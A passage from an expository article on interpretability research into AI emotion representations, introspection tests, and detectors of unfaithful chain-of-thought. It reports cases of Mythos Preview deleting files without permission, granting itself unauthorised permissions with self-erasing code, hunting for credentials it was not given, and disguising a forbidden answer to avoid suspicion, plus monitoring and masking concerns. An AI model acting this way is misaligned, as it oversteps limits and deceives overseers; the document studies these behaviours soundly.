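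Anthropic had seen this behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and attributed it to training questions with incorrectly labelled answers. In Mythos Preview, it also occurred with variable names in code, which suggests that memorised sequences can cause it more generally. Anthropic estimates that it appeared in about 0.01 percent of training transcripts, roughly 70 percent less often than with Opus 4.6. The model usually recovered, but sometimes it submitted an empty answer.

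The researchers averaged the activity of the emotion vectors over 40 episodes. When the model first wrote the wrong answer, activity rose sharply in the vectors for negative emotions, especially "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged". It stayed high during the thrashing and returned to normal when the model recovered. Vectors such as "safe", "content" and "calm" showed the opposite pattern.

The tone is distressed and matching emotion concepts are active, but the averages don't show that these concepts caused either the tone or the repeated mistakes. If memorisation explains the mistakes, the emotion concepts may be a response to them. We also use "stubborn" and "obstinate" for someone who keeps doing the same thing, so those vectors might reflect the repetition rather than an emotion. Suppressing the vectors during an episode, with a suitable control, would help to show whether they cause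 the tone or the mistakes.

Longer failures produced a similar pattern. In one transcript, Mythos Preview needed a command-line tool that returned no output, and it tried 847 times to get around the problem. The "frustrated" vector peaked early, and "desperate" rose gradually while the model added comments to its code about how desperate it was getting. The "sorry" vector rose near the end, as the model repeatedly drafted an apology to the user.

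An attribution graph for that apology might well lead back to "sorry" features. This would be true but not very informative, because the broken tool presumably caused both the apology and the activation. Similarly, even if a "nervous" vector contributed to the tone of our nervous reply, the harsh message could have activated that vector, and "you criticised me" would then be a more useful explanation than "I was nervous".

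### Good moods and destructive actions

Experiments on an earlier version of Mythos Preview are evidence against keeping a model calm and content, though the Sonnet 4.5 results might seem to support it. Anthropic collected transcripts of coding sessions in which the model had taken a destructive action without permission, such as deleting files. The researchers cut off each transcript just before the action and had the model continue from there, with and without steering.

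| Vectors added | Deliberation before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as "frustration" and "paranoia" | More | Fewer |
| Careful character traits, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

The unsteered transcripts followed the same pattern. Positive emotions were more active and negative ones less active before destructive actions than at similar moments when the model stopped to think. Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act at once, while negative ones make it stop and think, much as unhappy people tend to ruminate.

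"Calm" reduced bad behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 and "relaxed" increased it in Mythos Preview, but these results don't necessarily conflict, because they concern different models and different behaviour. A model that deletes files may not have considered the risk, so more deliberation helps. One that cheats on an impossible task has often considered it at length but has no acceptable way to succeed. The "nervous" result also fits the Mythos Preview pattern, because weakening a negative emotion made Sonnet 4.5 more likely to take a harmful action. Whether an emotion is pleasant therefore seems a poor guide to its effect on behaviour.

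Steering a feature more strongly doesn't always produce more of the same effect. In one Mythos Preview transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it hadn't been given. Strengthening a feature for unsafe and risky code reduced this behaviour because the model increasingly flagged the task as unsafe and refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced it, but the model then worked on the task by ordinary means. In our example, strengthening the criticism feature might lead the model to defend itself instead of apologising, so the researchers shouldn't expect it to make every reply hesitant.

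### Emotions or situations

Vectors built from stories about desperate people will also respond to the situations in which people despair, such as running out of options. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, proposes that the model's behaviour may depend on how it represents the situation. If so, steering with emotion vectors would often work, but the vectors would pick up only the part of this representation that people describe in emotional terms.

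"Paranoia" and "perfectionist" had the same effect on destructive actions, although paranoia is an emotional state and perfectionism is a character trait. We would expect this if both make the model treat its situation as one that calls for care.

Peiris also points to an episode in which Mythos Preview tried to prove an inequality that can't be proved. The "desperate" vector became more active during the failed attempts and less active when the model settled for a trivial special case. The "hopeful" and "satisfied" vectors became more active as it presented a final proof, which was wrong. Peiris finds it hard to explain why a wrong proof would bring satisfaction if the vectors track emotions. I would expect a person who believed the proof to be satisfied with it, so this evidence seems weak.

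People can act out of desperation and still write calmly, so desperation could have caused the cheating in Sonnet 4.5 even though adding it did not produce visibly desperate text. The situational account is also hard to refute, a weakness Peiris attributes to its rival. If the model does whatever fits its situation, almost any behaviour can be made to fit by describing the situation in the right way.

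The test Peiris proposes is more convincing than these arguments. In one episode, an early version of Mythos Preview gave itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have, using code designed to disable itself afterwards. In another, it accidentally saw an answer it had been told not to look up, then submitted that answer with a wide margin of error to avoid suspicion. Anthropic reported that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active in these episodes, but didn't report readings from emotion vectors. If the emotion vectors didn't change while the concealment features were active, monitoring them would miss some of a model's most worrying behaviour.

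Researchers could run a similar test on the nervous reply, because being criticised is a situation and nervousness is an emotion. They could suppress the "nervous" vector while holding the criticism feature at its normal value, and then do the reverse. If suppressing "nervous" left about 58 hesitant replies, as suppressing the random direction did, the emotion concept would have been active without causing the hesitant tone.

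### Whether the model feels anything

None of these experiments can show whether the chatbot felt nervous. Anthropic makes this point about Sonnet 4.5, and it doesn't treat the readings from Mythos Preview as evidence for or against subjective experience. The vectors respond to a fictional character's fear as well as to the assistant's, so an active "afraid" vector doesn't imply that anyone is afraid.

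Anthropic claims that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on human emotions and driven by emotion concepts. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) finds only partial support for this weaker claim. Human emotions have variable neural signatures, while the representations in Claude are consistent and discrete. Emotions in biological systems also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, whereas those in Claude, according to the paper, only modulate its output. The Mythos Preview results fit this last objection less well, because steering with emotion vectors changed how much the model deliberated before acting.

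Developers might train a model until its emotion readings look good. The model might then stop showing a "nervous" vector without any change in whatever the vector was supposed to indicate. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 3 Model Welfare* warns that by relying on self-reports and emotion representations, Anthropic risks optimising those measures themselves. Anthropic also worries that training a model to suppress emotional expression could teach it to mask what it represents internally. While training Mythos Preview, Anthropic sometimes used signs of negative emotion to find and fix badly designed tasks, but it reports that it never used feature activations as a direct training signal.

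## Testing whether a self-report comes from the state it describes

A chatbot's report that it was unsure may well be correct. But if the user's question was ambiguous, anyone who read it could have guessed the same, because ambiguous questions usually make people unsure. Comparing the report with a probe for uncertainty wouldn't show whether it was such a guess, because a correct guess would also agree with the probe.

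*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows that a guess can easily be mistaken for self-knowledge. In one study it re-examines, researchers gave models false evidence, such as a claim that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the model internally represented the learned answer and the false one, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict the group. Llama-3-70B was right 46 percent of the time on one version of the measure and 54 percent on the other. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent two words, such as "France" and "Rome", before any layer has processed them. It scored 50 and 55 percent, so the model's accuracy didn't require access to its own state.

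A stronger test changes the internal state while the text stays the same. If the report follows the change, the text can't explain it.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for calling a report introspective. The report must be accurate. It must depend on the state it describes, which rules out a model that calls itself a transformer only because it was trained to. That dependence must be internal, not through text the model has already written. The model must also have registered that it is in the state. If researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it might begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because of the push, without having registered anything beforehand. Lindsey's experiments offer only indirect evidence on this last condition.

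### Concept injection

To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activation just before it replied to "Tell me about bread", then subtracted the average activation for other words. Concept injection adds this vector to the activations in an unrelated conversation:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the injection strength. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model, then asks the model whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The injection starts just before the question and continues through the reply.

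In an experiment in Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), a reply counted as a success if the model claimed to detect an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The order matters because steering makes models talk about the concept whether or not they detect the injection. The paper describes an earlier demonstration in which steering made Claude mention the Golden Gate Bridge constantly. That model seemed unaware of its fixation until it had seen itself mention the bridge repeatedly.

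Lindsey tested 50 words on a range of Claude models. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20 percent of the time when the injection used the most effective layer and strength. The models didn't detect injections that were too weak, and they could become incoherent or hallucinate when the strength was too high. One injection of "dust" led to a reply about a tiny speck, as though the dust were physically there. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models claimed to detect one.

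To check whether injections simply make a model say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the models normally answer no, and found no increase in yes answers. Random vectors had to be four times as strong as the concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model claimed a detection in only 9 of 100 trials. Opus 4.1 still detected 18 percent of injections when the prompt invited it to discuss a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, which suggests that it wasn't claiming detections just as a pretext for talking about the concept.

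Explaining the set-up seems to help. When the prompt was only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

A successful test verifies only part of the model's reply. After being injected with a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly reported something related to shouting, but also called it "overly intense". Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments.

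A second experiment is closer to an ordinary request for an explanation. Lindsey showed the model a sentence about a crooked painting, asked what word came to mind, and forced the reply to be "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey injected "bread" into the activations that preceded the forced reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Injecting it after the reply had no similar effect, so the claim of intent depended partly on the model's state before the word appeared. But the model also confabulated a reason for saying "bread", a short story in which the word came after the line about the painting.

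### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. The table gives the rates for the best layer, counting only coherent replies.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect an injection | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the concept correctly | 13.9% | 12.9% |
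| Claimed a detection without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

There were only 30 control trials, so even if Qwen falsely claimed a detection 9 percent of the time, it would have about a 6 percent chance of making no false claims in them.

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and about three quarters of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald found that the wrong guesses were common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong guesses should be related to it, such as "piano" for "guitar".

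Two changes to the experiment affected naming and detection differently. In the original prompt, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok". Replacing this with the injected word improved naming more than detection at every layer. Stopping the injection before Qwen began its reply hardly changed how often it claimed a detection, but when the injection was at later layers, Qwen mentioned the concept much less. Correct names also came later in the reply than wrong ones, after about 43 words rather than 12 at one layer. This suggests that the continuing injection gradually pushed the right word into the text. Much of the correct naming could therefore be ordinary steering.

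Detecting an influence on a decision is very different from identifying it when the goal is to explain the decision. If a screening model could detect only that something unusual had affected its decision, its report wouldn't show whether that influence was the applicant's name.

Even claims of detection need care, because an injection can also make a model more likely to say "yes" to unrelated questions. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say it about itself, so Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on layers where it was not. At one of these, with a strong injection, Qwen still claimed in 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands, and in 16 percent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect real injections more often than that, so the bias doesn't explain all of its detection claims.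 In a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, it does. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that injections pushed that model towards "yes" just as much on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

Singh and colleagues also object that, in the original design, "my activations were altered" and "my state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. They added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even when instructed to distinguish the two cases. The models may therefore be responding to anything unusual rather than detecting tampering. A simple program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever some number exceeded a threshold would often be right without representing its own state.

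### A default answer of "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reaches its yes or no answer. They found "gate" features that are active by default and promote "no", much like the "can't answer" features in Haiku. An injection activates some of a very large number of earlier features, which they call evidence carriers. Each responds to changes in particular directions, and together they suppress the gates, allowing the model to say yes.

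The researchers tested this by setting the gates back to the values they have without an injection. Claims of detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into normal ones, the model claimed up to 25.1 percent of the time to detect injections that hadn't happened. Resetting the gates had less effect on naming. When the researchers started the reply with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", resetting the gates reduced how often the model named the concept from 57.7 to 46.2 percent of trials. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's view that detection and naming are largely separate.

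So detection involves more than a general bias towards answering yes, but the model may still be detecting anomalies in general. The evidence carriers include features related to interjections and changes of topic in ordinary text.

The ability to detect injections comes from post-training. Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40 percent of trials, whether or not there had been one. OLMo-3.1-32B could distinguish trials with an injection from those without only after developers had trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

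Training also seems to teach models to deny having thoughts. At a low injection strength, Gemma detected 10.8 percent of injections. After the researchers removed a direction involved in refusing requests, it detected 63.8 percent, but its false claims rose from zero to 7.3 percent. Adding a vector trained for the task raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points without any false claims.

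A "no" from the unmodified model is therefore weak evidence that nothing was injected. If half the trials contain an injection and the model detects 10.8 percent of them, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50 to 47 percent. The prompt can also affect how often the model detects an injection. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) stopped injecting before they asked the question, so the model could rely only on traces left in earlier activations. By default, the injection had a negligible effect on the model's answers. When the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access such traces, the model identified 39.9 percent of injections, with 0.8 percent false positives.

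### A state that changes behaviour but not the report

The nervous chatbot raises the question of whether models can report an emotional state, not just an injected word. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) used a direction that tracks descriptions of pain. This direction is similar to the emotion vectors and, like them, is not evidence that a model feels anything. Ferrara added it to three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters while they worked on neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. The models could choose pain, sadness, fear, a non-emotional push or nothing.

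Steering changes what a model writes, so the model might infer its state by rereading its answer. To control for this, as tests of self-reports often must, Ferrara also showed each model its altered answer without the injected state. Correct reports would suggest that the model had used the state itself only if they were more frequent than in this text-only condition.

The injected state almost never produced a correct report where the text alone had failed to. In the two smaller models, Ferrara tested 108 combinations of model version, emotion, wording and strength, with 120 tasks each. It never happened in 106 of them, and it happened once in the other two. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named the pain in 2,880 steered trials.

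A probe could still separate pain from sadness almost perfectly at the point where the report began, and after a little training the smaller models learned to report the state on every new task. The state also affected decisions. Given a choice between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a desk lamp, Qwen2.5-32B deleted the photographs in 80 to 83 percent of trials under the pain direction, compared with 16 to 29 percent under the sadness direction.

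"Pain" may not be the best label for the direction, because steered models completed "I feel:" with words such as "guilty" and "worthless", but never with words for physical pain. The models could have registered something that the five options didn't describe. But this doesn't explain why the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B reported every time that nothing had changed. Larger models might do better, as they did with injected concepts. For these three models, a denial doesn't show that the state was absent or that it had no effect.

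### Training models to explain themselves

If models don't report their states by default, developers could train them to. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* used the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers for this training. The researchers taught models to predict three things:

- what kind of text activates a given feature;
- whether and how an answer changes when activations from another prompt replace the original ones, for example activations from a sentence about Rome in one about Paris;
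- whether and how an answer changes when a hint such as "Hint: B" is removed from a multiple-choice question.

In each case, the researchers ran the experiment on an unchanged target model and trained a second model, the explainer, to predict the result. The explainer started as either a copy of the target or a different model. If a model has special access to its own workings, the copy should predict better. The table shows the share of predictions about Qwen3-8B that were entirely correct.

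| What the explainer predicted | Copy of Qwen3-8B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B, trained | Qwen3-8B, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing activations | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Training made the larger difference, but the copy also did clearly better than the other model. The untrained Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in only 8.6 percent of cases, but the answer changed in about half. The improvement is useful because models often leave the hint's influence out of their chains of thought.

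On descriptions of features in Llama-3.1-8B, a trained copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 74.1. Two models closely related to the target did about as well as the copy. Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and a version of Llama-3.1-8B tuned to follow instructions scored 77.1. The researchers conclude that an explainer does well when its activations resemble the target's, which suggests that a model's advantage in explaining itself comes from this similarity.

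A copy that predicts the effect of a hint may also, in effect, be answering the question twice, once with the hint and once without. Singh and colleagues make this point about related work in which models predict their own behaviour. The prediction would be right and would depend on the model's internals, but it would be a simulation of the decision rather than a record of it.

The training still has practical advantages. With 0.8 percent of the training features, the copy of Llama reached 71 percent of its final score for descriptions, while Qwen reached 35 percent of its final score. But the explanations have the same limits as the experiments used for training, and the paper recommends checking them against more rigorous methods when much is at stake. An explainer trained on hints also hasn't learned to report other states, such as whether it was nervous.

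### Deception features and claims of experience

Claims of conscious experience are the hardest self-reports to test, because nobody knows which internal state to compare them with. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, investigated whether such claims are role-play. They told seven commercial models to focus on their own focusing, then asked about any direct subjective experience. The models claimed to have such experience in 66 to 100 percent of trials. With other prompts, six of the seven almost never did, but Claude 4 Opus did every time, even without a preparatory prompt.

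Berg and colleagues then gave the same kind of prompt to Llama 3.3 70B while suppressing or amplifying several features labelled as deception or role-play. The model said it was conscious in 96 percent of 50 trials when the features were suppressed and in 16 percent when they were amplified. If the model were role-playing when it claimed to be conscious, amplifying the features should have made those claims more common. They suggest that the model may instead be role-playing when it *denies* having experiences.

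As support, the paper reports that the same features affected answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The score was 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. The features seem related to truthfulness, though the gap could come mostly from amplification making the answers worse. More importantly, a model can answer honestly about a misconception only because it has learned the facts. Suppressing deception can't make its reports about its own experience accurate unless it also has some access to that experience.

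Another explanation is that developers train models to deny being conscious, and suppressing the features weakens the effect of this training. Berg and colleagues reply that the same suppression had little effect on violent, sexual and other content that training also discourages, and produced no claims of experience without the self-focus prompt. These are good reasons to doubt that suppression loosens restrictions in general, but they are less convincing against the possibility that it weakens this one denial, an effect that might appear only when the conversation already invites talk of experience. Berg and colleagues accept that they can't rule out a partial effect of this kind.

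*Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) reports that removing safety training from three models made them attribute minds more readily to almost everything they were asked about and endorse all 13 supernatural beliefs tested more strongly. That was a different intervention, but it shows that weakening a model's training can shift many of its opinions at once, so a rise in claims of experience isn't necessarily a sign that the model has become more honest.

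*Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) favours a possibility that Berg and colleagues also mention. The model may produce talk of experience by drawing on what people have written about themselves, without representing this as a performance. Role-play features would then not help produce the claims, so suppressing those features wouldn't make the claims disappear. This doesn't explain why the claims became more common, but if the suppression also weakened the model's denials of experience, the two together would account for both results without the model having any experience.

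In a concept injection experiment, researchers know that they injected the concept "bread", so they can check whether the model's report is correct. Here the researchers changed what the model says about experience but had no independent measure of experience. The result is therefore evidence about what controls the model's claims, but not about whether those claims are true.

### Explanations that nobody has tampered with

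When the chatbot explains that it sounded unsure because the question was ambiguous, nobody has injected anything into it, and its uncertainty, if it has any, fits the conversation. If models detect injections mainly by responding to something odd, their success gives us little reason to trust this report, because nothing odd is present. A model that fails to detect injections might still report its uncertainty accurately. Models never encounter injections in training, but they may have learned to track ordinary uncertainty because it helps them answer.

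There is even less evidence for the "because" in a model's self-report. In most of the injection tests, researchers ask the model what state it is in, not what that state caused. The exception is the experiment with the forced reply, where the model made up the cause. A denial such as "your tone didn't affect me" is weak evidence because some models strongly default to "no".

The self-report can still be tested directly. Researchers could keep the text of the hesitant reply fixed and let the model process the conversation again, with its uncertainty feature suppressed only at the words of that reply. They would then ask whether it had been unsure. Suppose it says yes in 80 of 100 trials without the change and in 79 with it. The text alone would then be enough to produce the report, or the researchers would have suppressed the wrong thing. If the count fell to 30, while suppressing a random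 direction left it near 80, the report would depend on the state. (These numbers are invented.)

Even that result would support only "I was unsure", and not the claim that the ambiguity had made the chatbot sound nervous.

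## Deciding what the evidence shows

Anyone who relies on these tests needs a verdict on each claim in an explanation and needs to know which claims nobody has managed to test. Four verdicts are enough: supported, incomplete, contradicted and undetermined.

### What each verdict requires

A claim is supported when it has passed a test it could have failed. In such a test, researchers make their prediction before changing the stated cause in the original model. The claim passes if the output changes as predicted, and by clearly more than under a matched control of the kind Eftekharizadeh's standard requires. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be reproducible as well as falsifiable, so the effect should also appear on a new set of prompts.

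An explanation is incomplete when the causes it gives are supported but the tests also found a cause it leaves out. This verdict applies to a whole explanation, while the other three apply to single claims.

A well-controlled result contradicts a claim when the two can't both be true. If a model reliably responds differently to CVs that differ only in the name, that contradicts "the name played no part". A feature's absence from an attribution graph doesn't by itself contradict a claim, because these graphs miss so much of the model's computation.

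Every other claim is undetermined, perhaps because nobody has run the test, the sample was too small, or the control had as large an effect as the real intervention. Researchers should treat each claim as undetermined until the results justify a different verdict. Otherwise, they will mistake an explanation that nobody has refuted for a faithful one.

The verdict also depends on how strong the claim is, as the invented results for the nervous reply show.

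| Claim | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity caused most of the hesitant replies | Clarifying the question lowers the count from 60 to 55, and the interval for the drop ends at 19 | Contradicted |
| Ambiguity caused some of them | The same drop, with an interval that includes zero | Undetermined |
| The harsh message caused some of them | Removing it lowers the count by 40, and suppressing the criticism feature lowers it by 36 more than the control does | Supported |
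| The chatbot was unsure | It says so in 80 of 100 trials, and in 79 with the uncertainty feature suppressed | Undetermined |

Ambiguity can't have caused most of the 60 hesitant replies if removing it prevents at most about 19 of them and the clarification was clear to the model. It could still have had a small effect, so researchers have to settle the exact wording of a claim before they test it.

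### When tools disagree

Many apparent disagreements between tools disappear once it is clear what each one measured. For example, a probe may detect uncertainty that the model represents but doesn't use. Suppressing that uncertainty won't change the model's output, but this doesn't contradict the probe's result.

If two tools give different results on the same question, a sensible rule is to trust the one that tests the claim more directly. For a claim about the prompt, the more direct test is to edit the prompt and rerun the original model, which involves no approximation. For a claim about an internal step, it is a controlled intervention on the original model. Attribution graphs, probes, J-lens lists and NLA descriptions are weaker evidence because they can suggest a cause but can't show that the output depended on it. If two controlled interventions conflict, the claim stays undetermined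 until someone finds out why.

An intervention without any effect shouldn't overrule an attribution graph until researchers have checked that no backup mechanism took over.

Counting the tools on each side is a poor way to settle a disagreement. Suppose an NLA, a probe and a sparse autoencoder all indicate that a model suspected it was being tested. All three were trained on the same model's activations and are applied to the same activation. If that activation contains something that often accompanies suspicion, such as the topic of AI safety, all three can give the same wrong result. Their agreement is good evidence that the activation contains something they all detect, but much weaker evidence that it is suspicion.

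A second tool adds more evidence when its mistakes are independent of the first tool's. Suppose two tools each wrongly flag 8 percent of true explanations. If their mistakes were independent, both would wrongly flag about 6 true explanations in 1,000. If they always made the same mistakes, both would wrongly flag 80, and the second tool would add nothing. Most pairs of tools probably fall in between. It is better to pair a probe with a prompt edit than with another probe, because a prompt edit doesn't read activations and goes wrong for different reasons.

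### Predicting whether a step is correct

Nobody can trace thousands of explanations by hand. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) automated the use of attribution graphs for a related task, predicting whether a step in a chain of thought is correct. They call the method Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV).

Researchers trained a transcoder for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B and had the model solve problems step by step. For each written step, they built an attribution graph at the step's last token and reduced it to a list of numbers, including how many features were active, how strongly they were active, how densely they were connected, and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output. They then trained a classifier to predict from these numbers whether the step was correct. The classifier isn't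 given the features' labels, so its predictions depend on these measurements of the graph rather than on what the features represent.

A larger model and a program each labelled the steps in the Boolean logic and arithmetic problems, and the researchers kept only the steps on which the two agreed. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, they used only the larger model's labels. They discarded every step after the first mistake in a chain, because a later step can be a correct calculation with a wrong number. The ten baselines used either the model's output scores or its activations without a graph.

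| | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Incorrect steps | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUC of CRV | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| AUC of the best baseline | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Correct steps that CRV flags when it catches 95% of errors | 79% | 37% | 80% |
| The same for the best baseline | 88% | 63% | 86% |

CRV beat every baseline, but even at its best, most of the steps it flags as wrong would be correct. Among 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 are wrong. A threshold that catches 114 of these also flags about 3,660 correct steps, so only 3 percent of the flagged steps are wrong. Zhao and colleagues regard CRV as a scientific instrument that needs too much computation for everyday use.

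What the classifier learned also depended on the tasks it was trained on. After training on arithmetic alone, it had an AUC of only 0.57 on GSM8K, below the best baseline. Training on all three tasks together brought its GSM8K AUC back to 0.71.

In one case, the model had to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). It added 5 and 9, then multiplied 7 by 14 too early, and CRV flagged that step. The researchers found a highly active feature associated with multiplication and set it to zero. The model then added 7 to 14 first and reached the correct answer, 147.

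### Incorrect reasoning and unfaithful reasoning

The model may well have given a faithful description of the wrong step in that example. It wrote that it was multiplying 7 by 14, and the intervention suggests that a multiplication feature drove the step. By contrast, Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is correct arithmetic but doesn't describe how the model got its answer. An alarm from CRV is therefore a reason to check the arithmetic, but not to think that the model misdescribed what it did.

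*FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,183 chains of thought from four models and recorded separately whether each answer was right and whether each chain was faithful.

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

Almost a quarter of the right answers came with a reasoning chain labelled unfaithful, and nearly half of the wrong ones came with a chain labelled faithful. The correlation between right answers and faithful chains is only 0.29.

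These numbers are only as reliable as the labels. Shen and colleagues regard a model's internal reasoning as unobservable, so they had two experts read each question, reasoning chain and answer for signs such as skipped steps, a one-sided case for the chosen option, or an unexplained change of mind. The experts discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve. The paper reports high agreement (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), but the experts reached it after these discussions.

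Nobody examined the models' internal activity, so the labels describe how faithful a chain of thought appears to a careful reader, which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. A step missing from the text may also be missing from the computation, in which case leaving it out is faithful. An annotator would also probably have accepted Haiku's orderly account of carrying the 1.

Some labels are also debatable. One chain traces "coma" to a Greek word for deep sleep and concludes that the word didn't originally stand for anything. The annotators marked the chain as unfaithful because its conclusion contradicted its earlier reasoning, although the etymology seems to support the conclusion. Shen and colleagues plan to use interpretability tools to check whether their signs match the models' actual decision process.

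### Comparing a traced graph with the written reasoning

In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) used the same labels to train and test CIE-Scorer, a method that does look inside the model.

For each sentence of a chain, CIE-Scorer selects a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed the sentence or what the model predicted next. It traces an attribution graph through only these tokens, which takes about half as much memory as CRV. A neural network then compresses the graph into a list of numbers. A second list comes from the model's activations at layer 15, averaged over the words in the sentence.

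The method then builds two graphs, one from each kind of list. Their nodes are the sentences, and their links reflect the sentences' order and similarity. The score is the distance between the graphs:

$$d = \min_{\pi}\left[(1-\alpha)\sum_{i,k}\pi_{ik}\,\lVert x_i-y_k\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\sum_{i,k}\sum_{j,l}\pi_{ik}\,\pi_{jl}\,(a_{ij}-b_{kl})^2\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the list for sentence $i$ in one graph, and $a_{ij}$ is the strength of its link to sentence $j$. In the other graph, $y_k$ and $b_{kl}$ are the corresponding list and link strength for sentences $k$ and $l$. The weights $\pi$ match the sentences of the two graphs as well as possible, and $\alpha$ sets how much the links count relative to the lists. The chain counts as unfaithful if the distance exceeds a threshold.

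Both graphs come from the same model's activations, so the distance between them does not directly compare the model's computation with its words. Training pushes this distance towards zero for chains labelled faithful and above a minimum for chains labelled unfaithful. A large distance therefore means that a chain resembles those that annotators labelled unfaithful, whether or not its written steps differ from the model's actual steps.

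The table gives F1 scores for chains of thought from Llama 3.1 8B. F1 combines the share of unfaithful chains that a method flags with the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful. A perfect score is 100.

| Method | Logic | Common misconceptions | Algebra | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding mistakes to the chain | 47.9 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 51.6 |
| CRV, adapted to detect unfaithful chains | Out of memory | 66.7 | 62.8 | Out of memory |
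| Language model judging each step | 59.4 | 67.3 | 70.3 | 69.2 |
| Language model judging the whole chain | 77.7 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 |
| CIE-Scorer | 60.8 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 79.7 |

Shen and colleagues report that CIE-Scorer had the best score on all four datasets, but they didn't compare it with the whole-chain judge from the earlier benchmark paper. That judge, which uses only the text, scores 17 points higher than CIE-Scorer on logic and 5 points lower on algebra. This comparison is rough because CIE-Scorer needs some of the chains for training and the judge doesn't. Each dataset also has at most 100 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

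A judge of the text does well, as expected, because the annotators who produced the labels read only the text. A tool that correctly detected a hidden cause would therefore lose points whenever the annotators had missed it. The scores measure agreement with careful readers, so they can't establish which method is best at finding false explanations.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose we knew a tool's error rates. A company has 1,000 explanations, 100 of them false. The tool can check only a random 250, perhaps because the tracing fails on the rest. It catches 80 percent of the false explanations it checks and wrongly flags 8 percent of the true ones.

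| | False | True | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read and flagged | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Read and not flagged | 5 | 207 | 212 |
| Not read | 75 | 675 | 750 |

The company gets 38 alarms, 20 correct and 18 false. An alarm raises the chance that an explanation is false from 10 percent to about 53 percent. That isn't enough for a verdict of "contradicted", so the company should test the flagged explanations further.

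The lack of an alarm is worth much less. Of the 962 explanations without one, 80 are false, so the rate has fallen only from 10 percent to about 8.3 percent. If $b$ is the share of false explanations, $r$ the share the tool can read, $s$ the share of false ones it catches and $f$ the share of true ones it wrongly flags, then

$$P(\text{false} \mid \text{no alarm}) = \frac{b(1-rs)}{1-r\left[bs+(1-b)f\right]} = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{1-0.25 \times 0.152} \approx 0.083$$

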